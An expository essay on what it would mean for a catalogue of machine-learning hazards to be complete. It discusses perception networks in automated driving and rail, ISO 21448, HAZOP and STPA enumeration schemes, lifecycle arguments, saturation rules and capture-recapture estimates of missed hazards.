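# What it could mean for a catalogue of machine-learning hazards to be complete

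## What a hazard catalogue lists and what "complete" asserts

In the safety engineering of machine learning, a hazard catalogue is a published list of ways a learned component can come to behave unsafely. Many such catalogues concern perception, the part of an automated vehicle, train or robot that turns camera images and other sensor readings into statements such as "pedestrian ahead". Engineers usually build this part from a deep neural network (DNN), a many-layered mathematical function whose parameters a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. Because nobody writes down the rules by which such a network tells a pedestrian from a lamp post, engineers cannot check those rules for mistakes, but they can start from a list of known weaknesses.

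The lists feed into an assurance case, a document that sets out a structured argument, with evidence and explicit assumptions, that a system meets some top-level claim. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) takes this definition from an international standard and describes assurance cases as a way to argue for the safety of components that existing standards do not yet cover. An assurance case is usually called a safety case when its top-level claim is that the system is acceptably safe. The top-level claim branches into narrower claims, down to evidence such as test results. Each branching is valid only if the narrower claims together establish the one above.

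*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) builds an argument of this kind on a catalogue and tries part of it on a driverless regional train. A team of AI, railway and safety specialists takes a list of concerns from the literature and removes any that do not apply. For example, "problems with synthetic data" matters only if the developers used synthetic data. The team splits each remaining concern into specific goals and gives every goal a requirement that the evidence either meets or fails. The team then measures and repairs the component until it meets all the requirements, and concludes that the concerns are absent.

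All of those steps can succeed and the train can still be dangerous, because a hazard missing from the list gets no goal, requirement or test. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the list omits nothing important. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) say that anyone releasing an automated driving system must show that they have identified, understood and mitigated *all* safety-related concerns. Schnitzer and colleagues, more cautiously, call their list extensible and add that addressing everything on it yields no estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm.

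### From a gap in the training data to a missed stop sign

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which ISO has listed for revision since October 2025. The standard deals with vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing has failed, because the function itself is inadequate for road conditions. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics and software.

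ISO calls such a shortfall a functional insufficiency. It is either a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability, and it can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance of a driving scenario, activates it. If the insufficiency is in one component, that component's wrong or missing result is called an output insufficiency. Alone or together with others, it contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. ISO uses "hazard" only for the potential source of harm that this behaviour creates. By that definition, most entries in a hazard catalogue are causes of hazards, several steps earlier in the chain.

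"Safety concern" is not an ISO term. Willers and colleagues introduced it for the underlying issues behind functional insufficiencies, and Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, placed it at the head of the ISO chain. One of their examples is a road sign that requires drivers to stop but looks like nothing in the training data:

1. Safety concern: the developers did not train the network on signs of this sort.
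2. Functional insufficiency: the network does not generalise to them.
3. Triggering condition: the vehicle comes to a junction that has one.
4. Output insufficiency: the network does not recognise the sign.
5. Hazardous behaviour: the vehicle does not stop.

The chain does not always end in a hazard. If the network mistakes the new sign for another that also requires stopping, the vehicle still stops.

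A network can also miss a stop sign because someone has fixed an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to mislead the network, near the junction. The sign itself may be an ordinary one, of a type the network has processed thousands of times. The concern here is brittleness, the tendency of networks to change their output sharply after a small change in the input. A monitor for unfamiliar data might help with the new sign, but for the patch Abrecht and colleagues suggest adversarial training (training on deliberately misleading inputs) or combining several sensors. They catalogue the sources of wrong outputs rather than the outputs themselves because the same wrong output can call for such different remedies.

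Other catalogues start from a different link. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann et al., 2020) lists five insufficiencies of deep networks: lack of generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. These are properties that a network lacks, whatever the reason. A proof that the five are exhaustive would not show that anyone had found all the reasons, and a full list of reasons need not resemble the five.

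### Fourteen safety concerns

Abrecht and colleagues, all at the automotive supplier Bosch, limit their catalogue to perception networks in automated driving. They assume that the sensors and the way the vehicle combines them stay fixed, and that people use the vehicle as its makers intended.

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A vehicle developed for motorways is outside its ODD on a mountain road. The open world is the environment in which the vehicle actually drives. It keeps changing, and nobody can list its contents in advance. The catalogue gives the example of electric scooters. Nobody foresaw them, many data sets contain none, and a detector trained on those data sets would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. Keeping a vehicle within its ODD reduces what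 it can encounter but doesn't make a full list possible. Even on a dry motorway in daylight, the vehicle could encounter anything that can fall off a lorry.

| Category | Safety concern | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Highly limited specifiability of the ODD | No description of the domain can go into every detail, least of all down to pixels |
| | Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | A finite data set misses parts of an endlessly varied world, rare events above all |
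| | Distributional shift over time | Seasons, fashions, new technology and ageing sensors move the input away from the training data |
| Data and data set preparation | Leakage in the development cycle | Near-identical images end up in both training and test data, which makes test scores unreliable |
| | Insufficient labelling quality | Wrong labels teach the network errors and distort its evaluation |
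| | Susceptibility to data biases | Some cases, such as wheelchair users, are scarce in the data, and attempts to correct this can have side effects |
| | Domain mismatch | The development data come from other cameras, other regions or a simulator |
| DNN characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of the model-building process | Choices of training data, architecture or training objective have unintended effects |
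| | Uncertainty quantification challenges | The network's confidence scores are a poor guide to whether it is right |
| | Brittleness | Changes that leave the meaning of a scene alone cause large changes in the output |
| | Incomprehensibility | Engineers cannot follow how the network arrives at an output |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | What designers want, what they write down and what training produces drift apart |
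| | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Average scores give a faraway object the same weight as a near one |
| | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Test data hold too few rare cases to show how the network handles them |

Some entries overlap, which Abrecht and colleagues do not consider a problem. Distributional shift over time and domain mismatch both describe input that differs from the training data, and a single drift detector may work for both. They list the two separately because a developer can choose the cameras but cannot control how the world around the vehicle changes. Overlap also does not make a catalogue incomplete, since a danger that falls under two entries is still listed.

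The entries are not all of one type, though. Brittleness makes a network produce wrong outputs, while a safety-agnostic metric lets a network that produces them, such as one that misses pedestrians, pass its tests. The 2020 definition by Willers and colleagues explicitly includes both types, defining a concern as either the direct root of an insufficiency or a black-box-like trait that makes safety hard to assess. Abrecht and colleagues define a concern as a source of an insufficiency but still list incomprehensibility and poor evaluation. Including both is sensible for a working tool, but anyone who calls the list complete has to decide whether it is meant to contain all the causes of wrong outputs, all the obstacles to finding them, or both.

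Abrecht and colleagues describe the catalogue as comprehensive and say it came out of discussions among safety experts, during which it grew from nine entries to fourteen. Expert discussion is a reasonable way to produce a list, but it is not by itself a reason to think the list is complete.

### The completeness claim

The missing premise can be written out. Let C be a catalogue, S a system, D the domain in which it operates, t a time and g a grain, meaning how coarse or fine the entries are. Let U(S, D, t) be the reference set: all the sources of unsafe behaviour that the word "all" is supposed to range over. The catalogue is complete when

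∀u ∈ U(S, D, t) ∃c ∈ C : c covers u at grain g.

In words, every member of the reference set falls under at least one entry. Until someone specifies U, "covers" and g, the formula makes no claim that could be false.

If U means "the sources we have thought of", every catalogue is complete on the day its compilers finish it. Less obvious choices about U matter just as much, such as whether to include adversarial attacks. Willers and colleagues give adversarial patches special attention because an attacker can alter the street without breaking into the vehicle's computer. ISO leaves cybersecurity threats outside the scope of ISO 21448. In the train study, Schnitzer and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks because a risk analysis rated their likelihood as negligible. The same catalogue, with no entry for attacks, could therefore be complete for the train and incomplete for a car.

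The arguments S, D and t also limit what a completeness claim covers. Kläs and colleagues discuss a stop-sign recogniser intended for public streets in Germany. A vehicle using it may cross into France, the authorities may redesign the sign, and over the years new kinds of building and road user will change the scenes in which signs appear. A completeness claim that was true of German streets in the year of release does not cover these changes. If the claim leaves out the place and the date, it cannot be checked.

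If "covers" is read loosely, any catalogue can easily be made complete. Adding the entry "other sources of wrong output" makes the formula true for every system, domain and time, but the list is no more useful than before, because the new entry gives an engineer nothing to test, measure or repair. Respectable entries can become almost as vague. Almost anything absent from a data set counts as "insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD", whether or not anyone knows what is absent. On a stricter reading, an entry covers a source of danger only if the work that the entry calls for would reveal that source or make it harmless. "Other sources of wrong output" then covers nothing. The drawback is that coverage becomes partly an empirical matter, since it depends on how good the methods attached to an entry are as well as on its wording.

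The usefulness of a true completeness claim depends on how finely the catalogue divides hazards. "Lack of robustness" applies to practically every learned component, and Schnitzer and colleagues consider it impractical to measure robustness as a whole. They keep dividing a concern until a metric can provide meaningful evidence. For the network that finds the track in the train's camera image, this results in six operating conditions: sensor noise, adverse lighting, external influences on the sensor such as dust or droplets, adverse weather, partial occlusion and geometrical transformations. The network has to reach a preset performance threshold on a separate data set for each condition.

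Six entries cover the six conditions taken singly. But droplets on the lens at dusk are a different test from droplets at noon, and six conditions can occur in 63 different combinations of one or more. The list is complete if U contains only the 6 single conditions but incomplete if U contains all 63 combinations, and the list does not specify which. Grouping the entries of a complete fine-grained list under headings gives a complete coarse list, but a complete set of headings does not guarantee that the entries under them are complete. Engineers may correctly include the heading "adverse lighting", for example, and test darkness but forget a low sun. Schnitzer and colleagues warn of this difficulty, noting that splitting a concern into goals can lose information and that someone has to show the split to be complete and sound.

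### Kinds of concern and triggering conditions

Much of the disagreement about whether a catalogue can be complete comes from confusing two reference sets at different points in the ISO chain. One set contains the kinds of underlying issue, such as brittleness or poor labels, and the other contains the triggering conditions, which are the actual circumstances in which a network will fail.

The electric scooter shows the difference between kinds of concern and triggering conditions. "Distributional shift over time" would have covered it before the first scooter was sold, but a list of triggering conditions drawn up then would have left it out. So a catalogue can name every kind of concern while every existing list of triggering conditions has gaps. The kinds may well be few enough to fit on a page. There is little hope of listing every triggering condition in an open world. Abrecht and colleagues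 hold that nobody can anticipate all the rare cases, and Willers and colleagues note that even a careful analysis of factors such as daylight, weather and the appearance of objects is prone to incompleteness. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point to the possibility of a heavy tail, a very large number of separate hazards that each occur extremely rarely. If so, removing the common hazards would still leave a substantial part of the risk.

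In the train study, Schnitzer and colleagues derive the six conditions from the ODD but concede that it is difficult to assert that the list is complete, and they add a separate search for unknown conditions that degrade performance. For open-world systems generally, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes effort shifting from guaranteeing safety against known operating parameters to anticipating novel inputs. ISO 21448 requires evidence that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable.

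A complete list of kinds of hazard does not rule out any of the particular circumstances in which vehicles fail. It supports the weaker conclusion that the engineers looked for trouble under every heading where it could arise. How much this improves safety depends on how thoroughly they looked. A safety case that argues from "we have addressed all fourteen concerns" to "no triggering condition remains" has switched its reference set from kinds of hazard to particular circumstances.

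Each of four arguments for completeness replaces U with a different set. The first is that an analyst has exhausted a generative scheme by pairing every part of a system with every guide word (a prompt such as "missing" or "too late"), which makes U the set of pairs the scheme can produce. The second is that independent catalogues agree, which makes U the set of sources that people using such methods can find. The third limits the claim to a defined operating domain, so U contains the conditions spelled out in the domain's written description. The fourth is that the analyst has answered every known doubt, which makes U the set of objections people have raised so far.

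## Complete because every combination in a scheme was examined

Engineers who compile a hazard list by discussion stop when nobody can think of anything more, which depends on who is in the room. With a generative scheme, they stop once they have considered every prompt for every part of the system, a point called closure. Whether they have thought of everything becomes a finite check that an outside reviewer can repeat by counting.

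Fault tree analysis, an older and very common method, has no such end point. The analyst writes down an accident, then its possible causes, then the causes of those causes. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, objects that an analyst can break down almost any cause further and in practice often stops when the causes are no longer obvious. One example is a fault tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which includes the possibilities that no alert appears and that the air traffic controller takes the alert for a false alarm, but omits the possibility that the controller does not notice the alert. A grid that paired every signal with the prompt "not received" would have led the analyst to consider that case.

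*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) similarly argues that, without a systematic method, AI developers cannot be highly certain that they have found every significant risk. If that is right, a systematic method is necessary, but a claim of completeness also requires that working through the method be sufficient to find them all.

### 884 combinations in a model of computer vision

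Chemical engineers developed hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) in the 1970s. A HAZOP team combines a quantity, such as the flow in a pipe, with guide words like "no", "more" and "reverse", and works out what each combination would mean and what it would lead to. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the procedure to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015).

A HAZOP begins with a model of the system. Vision algorithms differ greatly but all extract information from light, so the team modelled that process. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, interacts with objects and reaches a camera. The camera turns it into digital data, and an algorithm turns the data into a result. Information can be lost or distorted at every step, and a hazard is any circumstance that causes this. The team based the model partly on the rendering equation, which graphics programmers use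 to simulate what a camera would record. Much of the list of possible influences therefore comes from optics rather than from what the analysts happened to remember.

They divided the model into seven "locations": light sources, the medium, a single object, several objects interacting, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They described each location by parameters, 52 in all. The medium, for example, has transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. They used 17 guide words, counting pairs such as "close/remote" as one. Seven are standard in every HAZOP, and the other ten deal with space and time. Pairing every parameter with every guide word gives 884 combinations.

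At least three authors covered each location, then compared and discussed their results. A combination counted as meaningful if any contributor found a sensible interpretation of it. The work took a year and produced 947 entries. There are more entries than combinations because some combinations have several meanings, although others have none ("close" does not apply to the properties of a camera's electronics).

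One published entry combines the location "object", the parameter "texture" and the guide word "no", which the analysts read as "object has no texture". The consequence is that the object looks uniform, and the hazard is that the algorithm can find no reliable correspondences. This matters in stereo vision, where a computer works out distance by matching points in a left and a right image, and a blank white wall has no distinct points to match. Most vision engineers would have listed blank walls without any scheme, but fewer would have thought of what the analysts found under "aperture" and "where else", which is that reflections between the lenses can project the outline of the aperture into the picture, and the algorithm can mistake it for an object.

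Zendel and colleagues write of creating an "exhaustive checklist" of visual hazards, so that test data sets that include every relevant entry would be complete. In a short article for the magazine *ERCIM News*, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger write that engineers would select "the right 100 km" to test an algorithm instead of driving a million kilometres. Testing over so much less distance would rely heavily on the checklist.

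The team tried the checklist on stereo vision. Six experts went through the 947 entries, set aside 552 as not applicable and 106 as impossible to judge from existing test data, and kept 289. They then searched three well-known data sets for at least one example of each.

| Data set | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
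| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

All three data sets lacked many effects of several light sources, of the medium and of the sensor. Finding these gaps is an achievement of the method, because people need a list to compare a data set with before they can state what it lacks.

A second experiment tested whether the entries describe real difficulties. The evaluators outlined the image areas that contained a listed hazard and ran six stereo algorithms. In the outlined areas, the share of wrong pixels was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the share in the whole image, depending on the algorithm and the data set. Boxes of the same size placed at random had about the same error as the whole image. The KITTI results are the least reliable, because the laser scanner that supplied the true distances also worked poorly on reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces, and true values existed for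 only 37% of the pixels in the outlined areas.

The experiment is good evidence that the entries belong on the list, but it is no evidence that the list is complete, because it only looks for errors that match existing entries. A test of completeness would have to collect errors first and then check whether each one fits an entry.

### Dividing a component's life into phases

Another way to get an exhaustive scheme is to divide a system's life into phases. In 2021 Kläs and colleagues examined assurance cases based on a list of AI-specific insufficiencies, and they judged it hard to show that such a list is complete. They proposed structuring the argument by the phases of an AI component's life: specification, construction, analysis, testing and operation, with operation including maintenance and retirement.

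Kläs and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot in a factory that must recognise when a person signals that it has right of way. During specification, the developers define the task and the conditions in which the robot will work. During construction they train the model, and during analysis they look for ways to improve it. During testing they use new data to estimate how often the robot detects a signal that nobody gave. During operation they watch for conditions that differ from the specified ones. Every safety measure must take place in some phase, so an argument with a claim for each relevant phase covers the component's whole life. Kläs and colleagues use the phases to support two criteria of acceptable risk, with the same reasoning about completeness for both.

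The five phases cover the component's whole life, but they would do so whatever the developers did in them. If nobody thinks of checking the labels on the training images, the argument still covers all five phases but omits that check. Kläs and colleagues noticed the same gap in earlier work of this type, where someone still has to show that the list of requirements for each phase is complete. They also gave training, analysis and test data parallel lifecycles instead of adding a separate "data" phase, because data of different quality enter at different points. A lifecycle can be exhaustive with or without a data phase, so choosing between them means judging which one prompts developers to ask better questions about data.

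### Enumerating unsafe commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances or fails to give one that safety requires. Thomas (2013), in a doctoral thesis with the same title as the 2012 report, gave this idea a formal structure from which a computer can generate candidates. Each candidate has four elements, (SC, T, CA, Co):

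- SC is the controller, such as the door controller of a train.
- T is "provided" or "not provided".
- CA is the command, such as "open the doors".
- Co is the context, a combination of conditions such as "the train is moving".

Thomas describes the context of the door command by four variables with two values each: the train is moving or stopped, there is an emergency or not, the train is aligned with a platform or not, and someone is in the doorway or not. That makes 2⁴ = 16 contexts. If 𝒞𝒜 is the set of commands a controller can give and each variable Vᵢ has nᵢ possible values, the number of candidates for that controller is

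N = 2 × |𝒞𝒜| × n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ.

The door controller has four commands (open, stop opening, close and stop closing), so N = 2 × 4 × 16 = 128. Engineers then delete the candidates that cannot cause a hazard. Thomas calls the generated list a superset of the actual hazardous commands and the remaining work "essentially a trimming exercise", in which the team never has to add anything.

If this held without qualification, it would solve the completeness problem for unsafe commands, and engineers could go wrong only by deleting too much. Some deletions depend on assumptions. Thomas's table marks leaving the door closed as not hazardous when the train has stopped away from a platform and someone is caught in the doorway, on the assumption that alerting a crew member is the better response. A team whose assumption was wrong would delete a real hazard, and its table would look just as complete.

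The enumeration also takes the hazards, controllers, commands, variables and values as given. Thomas insists that the values of each variable cover every possibility. "Moving" and "stopped" do, since a train's speed is either zero or not, but "door open" and "door closed" leave out a door that is partly open. An engineer can find a missing value like this by logic alone, but not a missing variable. Thomas derives the variables from the hazards, so if nobody names a hazard at the start, its variables are missing too. Even the choice between "provided" and "not provided" leaves out timing. Opening the doors of a stopped train in an emergency is correct, but opening them too late is dangerous, so Thomas adds columns for commands that come too early or too late.

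Later tools automate more of the work within similar limits. *FSTPA-I* (2013) concentrates on systems whose variables take a finite number of discrete values. *FASR* (2026) offers "automated, complete identification" of unsafe control actions using formal system models, but it is complete only for what those models cover. Even a finite number of values can be too many to examine. Zendel and colleagues calculate that a greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels can take about 10^739,811 different forms, so nobody can tabulate the inputs of a camera-based detector the way Thomas tabulates the state of a door.

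*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) records that analysts have nonetheless applied STPA to learned perception. Their tables can contain a row such as "the vehicle does not brake while a pedestrian is in its path", which covers every missed pedestrian, whatever the reason. The row describes hazardous behaviour, the last link in the chain from ISO 21448, while brittleness and poor labels are several links earlier. Those causes come up only in STPA's next step, when analysts ask why the controller had a false picture of the world. Thomas says that this step still needs human input to identify many of the causal factors. A team could therefore have a complete table of unsafe commands and know very little about why its detector fails.

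### Bringing the development process into the grid

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), Qi, Conmy and colleagues tried to bring such causes into the scheme. Their method, HILLS, applies HAZOP at three levels: the whole system, the lifecycle of the machine-learning component, and the inside of the trained model. They illustrate it with an underwater robot that uses an object-detection network to find its dock.

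At the system level, the analysts combine the transmission of camera data with the guide word "no". The robot gets no data, takes no action and drifts erratically. "Misclassification" also appears at this level as a possible cause of a crash, but the level has no element for examining how training produced it. The lifecycle level includes such an element, "labelling". The analysts combine it with "wrong" to describe a person labelling images incorrectly, which lowers prediction accuracy, and they suggest checking the labels. At the innermost level, they examine blocks of the network, such as the image feature extractor, and find causes such as unsuitable settings. Some of the guide words are new: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for interference by an attacker) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label).

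Qi and colleagues write that HILLS "aims to exhaustively cover all potential hazards", but they acknowledge that hazards, causes and remedies may not be fully identifiable at the system level, and that an analysis confined to that level cannot find the deviations that arise during development. A team could therefore complete a conventional HAZOP grid and still miss everything that goes wrong in labelling. They also call choosing guide words "quite subjective" and say that the traditional set is unproven for machine learning. Their way of linking causes across levels works only in the ideal case where analysts have used identical guide words.

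The case study shows how the method works but doesn't measure what share of the robot's possible failures the method would catch. The advice on when to stop is circular. Analysts may skip the innermost level once they have found and mitigated all hazards at the other levels, but they need the analysis itself to determine whether they have found them all.

### What closure leaves unproved

The gap between closure and completeness can be stated exactly. Let P be the parameters of a scheme and W its guide words. For each pair (p, w), let D(p, w) be all the dangerous meanings the pair really has, and let R(p, w) be the meanings the analysts wrote down. Closure means that someone has considered every pair. Completeness means that the reference set U lies within the written record:

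U ⊆ ⋃ R(p, w).

Getting from closure to completeness takes two further premises:

- Adequacy of the model: U ⊆ ⋃ D(p, w), so every source of danger is a meaning of some pair.
- Exhaustion of the cells: R(p, w) = D(p, w) for every pair, so the analysts overlooked no meaning.

Counting cells supports neither of them. Adequacy depends on how the system and its surroundings work, and exhaustion depends on what the analysts know.

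The model behind CV-HAZOP follows information from the light source to the result. None of its seven locations is a training set, a person who labels images or a test procedure, so it has no obvious place for wrong labels or for near-identical images in training and test data, both of which Abrecht and colleagues list as safety concerns. The omission was reasonable in 2015, when the six algorithms in the stereo experiment all used hand-designed matching rules. If the "algorithm" location holds a deep network, the same model leaves out much of what determines whether the system works, but the grid and its count of 884 stay the same.

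Analysts make these choices before any combinations are counted. Under the CV-HAZOP instructions, they choose a set of parameters "adequate" to characterise each location, and they judge what is adequate. They can also choose the number of locations. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger present the model with five, treating the camera as one location and all objects as another. Both versions divide up the same flow of light, but each additional location gives analysts another occasion to consider which parameters matter.

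Analysts can examine a cell without finding every hazard that belongs in it. CV-HAZOP, for example, has locations for objects and a guide word, "other than", for situations that replace the expected one. A rider on an electric scooter is an object other than those a detector's designers expected, and so belongs in a cell that combines the two. Analysts who examined that cell before electric scooters became common could have written down something else.

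Interactions are also hard to cover, because a HAZOP considers one deviation at a time. Some of its cells do involve several things at once, since one location deals with interacting objects and the guide word "as well as" covers two lights shining on the same surface. But covering interactions more generally would mean examining pairs of combinations, and 884 combinations form 390,286 pairs. At the original analysis's pace of 884 a year, that would take more than 440 years. Most pairs would be uninteresting, but nobody could tell which without considering them.

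STPA does combine conditions systematically, since each context fixes all the variables together. But every additional two-valued variable doubles the table, and 20 of them give more than a million contexts for each command. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists this potential exponential growth as a drawback and proposes using language models for repetitive parts of the work. Thomas shortens tables by writing "doesn't matter" in place of some variables' values. For example, leaving the doors closed while the train is moving is safe whatever the other three variables are, so one row replaces eight. This shortcut depends on engineers knowing how a train door works, and nobody has equally good grounds for saying that dusk doesn't matter to a track-detection network when there are droplets on the lens.

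### Comparisons between schemes

Closure does not guarantee completeness, because two properly executed schemes for the same system and the same reference set can find different hazards. Thomas reports that STPA, applied to systems that already had traditional analyses, found the same hazardous scenarios and additional ones involving software and human error. This favours STPA, but it also shows that analysts had finished the earlier methods and left hazards undiscovered, and it gives no reason to think that the next method will find nothing new.

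Recent comparisons mostly concern which kinds of hazard a method can address. *UniSTPA* (2025), on driving systems that use learned components from sensor input to vehicle control, compares STPA with three traditional methods: fault trees, HAZOP, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA, which works through the ways each component can fail). It finds that the traditional methods cannot adequately analyse interactions between components, and that analysts mostly apply STPA to systems already in operation and so neglect data collection and training. Its claim that all current methods treat deep networks as black boxes is too sweeping, since HILLS has a level for the inside of the network, but its complaint about neglected development stages fits CV-HAZOP well.

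*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) compares STPA, FMEA, HAZOP and RBAT for ships that people supervise from shore. Its experts judged whether each method applies to data communication, human-machine interfaces, human operators and insufficiencies of the intended function. STPA and HAZOP, with extensions, apply to all four. FMEA does not address functional insufficiencies, which makes it a poor choice on its own for a perception network. The experts did not evaluate how far each method covers a category, so a tick in their table means that the method can find hazards of that kind, but not how many it would miss.

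### How defenders of closure can reply

One reply is that a scheme can include a catch-all. In CV-HAZOP, "other than" stands for the complete substitution of one situation for another, so any deviation of a listed parameter fits in a cell. This does little to guarantee completeness, because the cell, like the entry "other sources of wrong output", contains only what the analysts thought of. It is much more useful as a prompt, because an expert can work on "What other pattern could this light source produce?", whereas "What else could go wrong?" doesn't suggest where to start.

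CV-HAZOP keeps any meaning that at least one contributor finds, so having several analysts work on the same cells also reduces the chance of an oversight. If each of three analysts has a 30% chance of missing a particular meaning, and their oversights are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. But analysts who share a profession, a model and a set of guide words are likely to overlook the same things. Adding analysts does not help with a hazard that nobody knows about yet, or with one that people lack good words for.

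The better defence is that a scheme makes omissions easier to trace and repair. Zendel and colleagues say that their checklist is "not considered final" and that they will update it with lessons from testing and from systems in operation. If a vehicle fails because of something not on the list, the engineers can establish whether the model lacked a parameter, a guide word was missing, or the analysts missed a meaning in a cell they had examined. A new parameter adds 17 combinations and a new guide word adds 52, and any of these may contain related hazards that have not yet caused an accident. With an unstructured list, the engineers would add one line and have no particular reason to look further.

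This defence gives up the claim that closure makes a catalogue complete. A safety case can still assert that the engineers examined every combination of the stated parameters and guide words, and argue separately that the model behind them is adequate for the system. A reviewer can then direct most of the criticism at the model. Finding a missing element in a diagram of seven locations is hard, but much easier than finding what is missing from 947 entries.

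## Complete because independent catalogues agree

Analysts can finish one scheme and still miss hazards that another would reveal, so a natural remedy is to use several and see whether the later ones add anything new. Suppose a car maker, a railway laboratory and an insurer each list what can go wrong with a camera-based pedestrian detector, without seeing one another's work. The car maker's team fills in a HAZOP grid, the laboratory works from its own failed tests, and the insurer works from accident reports. If the third list contains nothing that the first two lack, a fourth team will probably not add much either, because teams with such different habits and evidence are unlikely to all miss the same large set of hazards.

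Comparing independent catalogues works even if no team is especially thorough, because independent teams rarely all overlook the same hazard. It also doesn't require anyone to defend a model of how information travels from a lamp to a computer, as using a grid does. The conclusion is only that such teams have little left to find by such methods. It doesn't cover hazards that no such team could find.

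### How interviewers decide when to stop

Saturation is the point at which more material adds nothing new, and the term comes from research based on interviews. Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, trace it to the sociologists Glaser and Strauss, who developed a way of building theories from interviews and observations. Under their rule, a researcher stops looking for more people to study once further data add nothing to a category of the theory, but must first seek out groups that "stretch diversity of data as far as possible".

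Later writers loosened the rule, and Saunders and colleagues distinguish four versions. A researcher may stop when the existing categories need no further development, when no new themes appear, when the data contain enough examples of themes chosen in advance, or when interviewees start repeating what others have said. For hazard catalogues, the difference between the first two matters most. A catalogue could stop gaining headings such as "brittleness" while engineers were still discovering new ways for networks to be brittle.

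*A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) expresses the second version as a calculation. The researcher counts the distinct themes in the first four to six interviews, then the new themes in the next two or three, and divides the second count by the first. A result of 5% or less, or of zero under a stricter setting, indicates saturation. If four interviews produce 40 themes and the next two add 2, the result is 5% and the researcher may stop. The number of people interviewed can be very small. In *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives* (2026), a study of Australian care homes that uses this method, the number of new codes fell from 22 with the first family carer to none by the fifth.

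The choice of denominator corrects an earlier mistake. Guest and two other researchers had analysed 60 interviews with sex workers in West Africa and identified 114 themes, 70% of them in the first six interviews and 92% in the first twelve. As Guest and colleagues point out, a measure that divides by all the themes in the finished data set must reach 100% at the last interview, however many themes a sixty-first person would have added. The 92% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that twelve interviews are nearly enough. Checking early hazard lists against a later merged list produces the same reassuring curve, however many hazards the merged list omits.

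Saunders and colleagues describe saturation as a prediction about the unobserved based on the observed, and consider its logic uncertain. How soon a study reaches saturation also depends on who takes part. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* notes that the people in the West African study were relatively alike and its aims narrow, so a more varied group would probably need more interviews. Guest and colleagues review a comparison across four cultures in which fewer than 16 interviews were enough at each site, but finding the themes that ran across all the sites took 20 to 40. Engineers trained in one industry could likewise reach saturation long before a mixed group would.

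Rare themes are a more serious difficulty. Guest and colleagues report a calculation that six randomly chosen people have a more than 99% chance of bringing up a theme that 55% of the population share. For a theme that 5% share, the same arithmetic gives only 26%. A sociologist may reasonably treat such a theme as marginal, but a hazard that only one specialist in twenty thinks of can be just as deadly as one that they all think of.

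### Estimating what two lists both missed

A team can use a stopping rule to decide whether to continue, but not to estimate how much is missing. Biologists estimate this by capture and recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count the marked ones. If half of the second batch are marked, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the pond. The usual formula is called the Lincoln-Petersen estimator.

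Software engineers adopted the method in the early 1990s for inspections. Several reviewers separately read the same design document and list its defects. The defects correspond to the fish, and each reviewer's list corresponds to a catch. If the reviewers report mostly the same defects, the team concludes that few remain, but if they report different ones, it orders another inspection.

For two hazard lists, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of entries, m the number they share and N the unknown total. If the teams worked independently, the first list should contain the same share of the second team's entries as of all hazards, so m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N. Rearranging gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

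N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one list has 14 entries, the other has 24, and they share 12. The estimated total is then N = 14 × 24 / 12 = 28. The two lists together contain 14 + 24 − 12 = 26 distinct entries, so about two are missing. The formula (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / m gives the number missing directly, here 2 × 12 / 12 = 2. This number depends on the entries that only one team found, so it is zero if either list contains everything on the other.

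Now suppose that there are actually 60 concerns. Of these, 28 appear in the textbooks and conference papers that both teams read, and the other 32 appear nowhere. Each team picks its entries independently from the 28. On average they will share 14 × 24 / 28 = 12 entries, as before, and the estimate will again be 28. But 34 concerns are now missing from both catalogues instead of 2, and we can't tell the two cases apart from the numbers 14, 24 and 12. If the teams had drawn equally on all 60 concerns, they would have shared only five or six on average.

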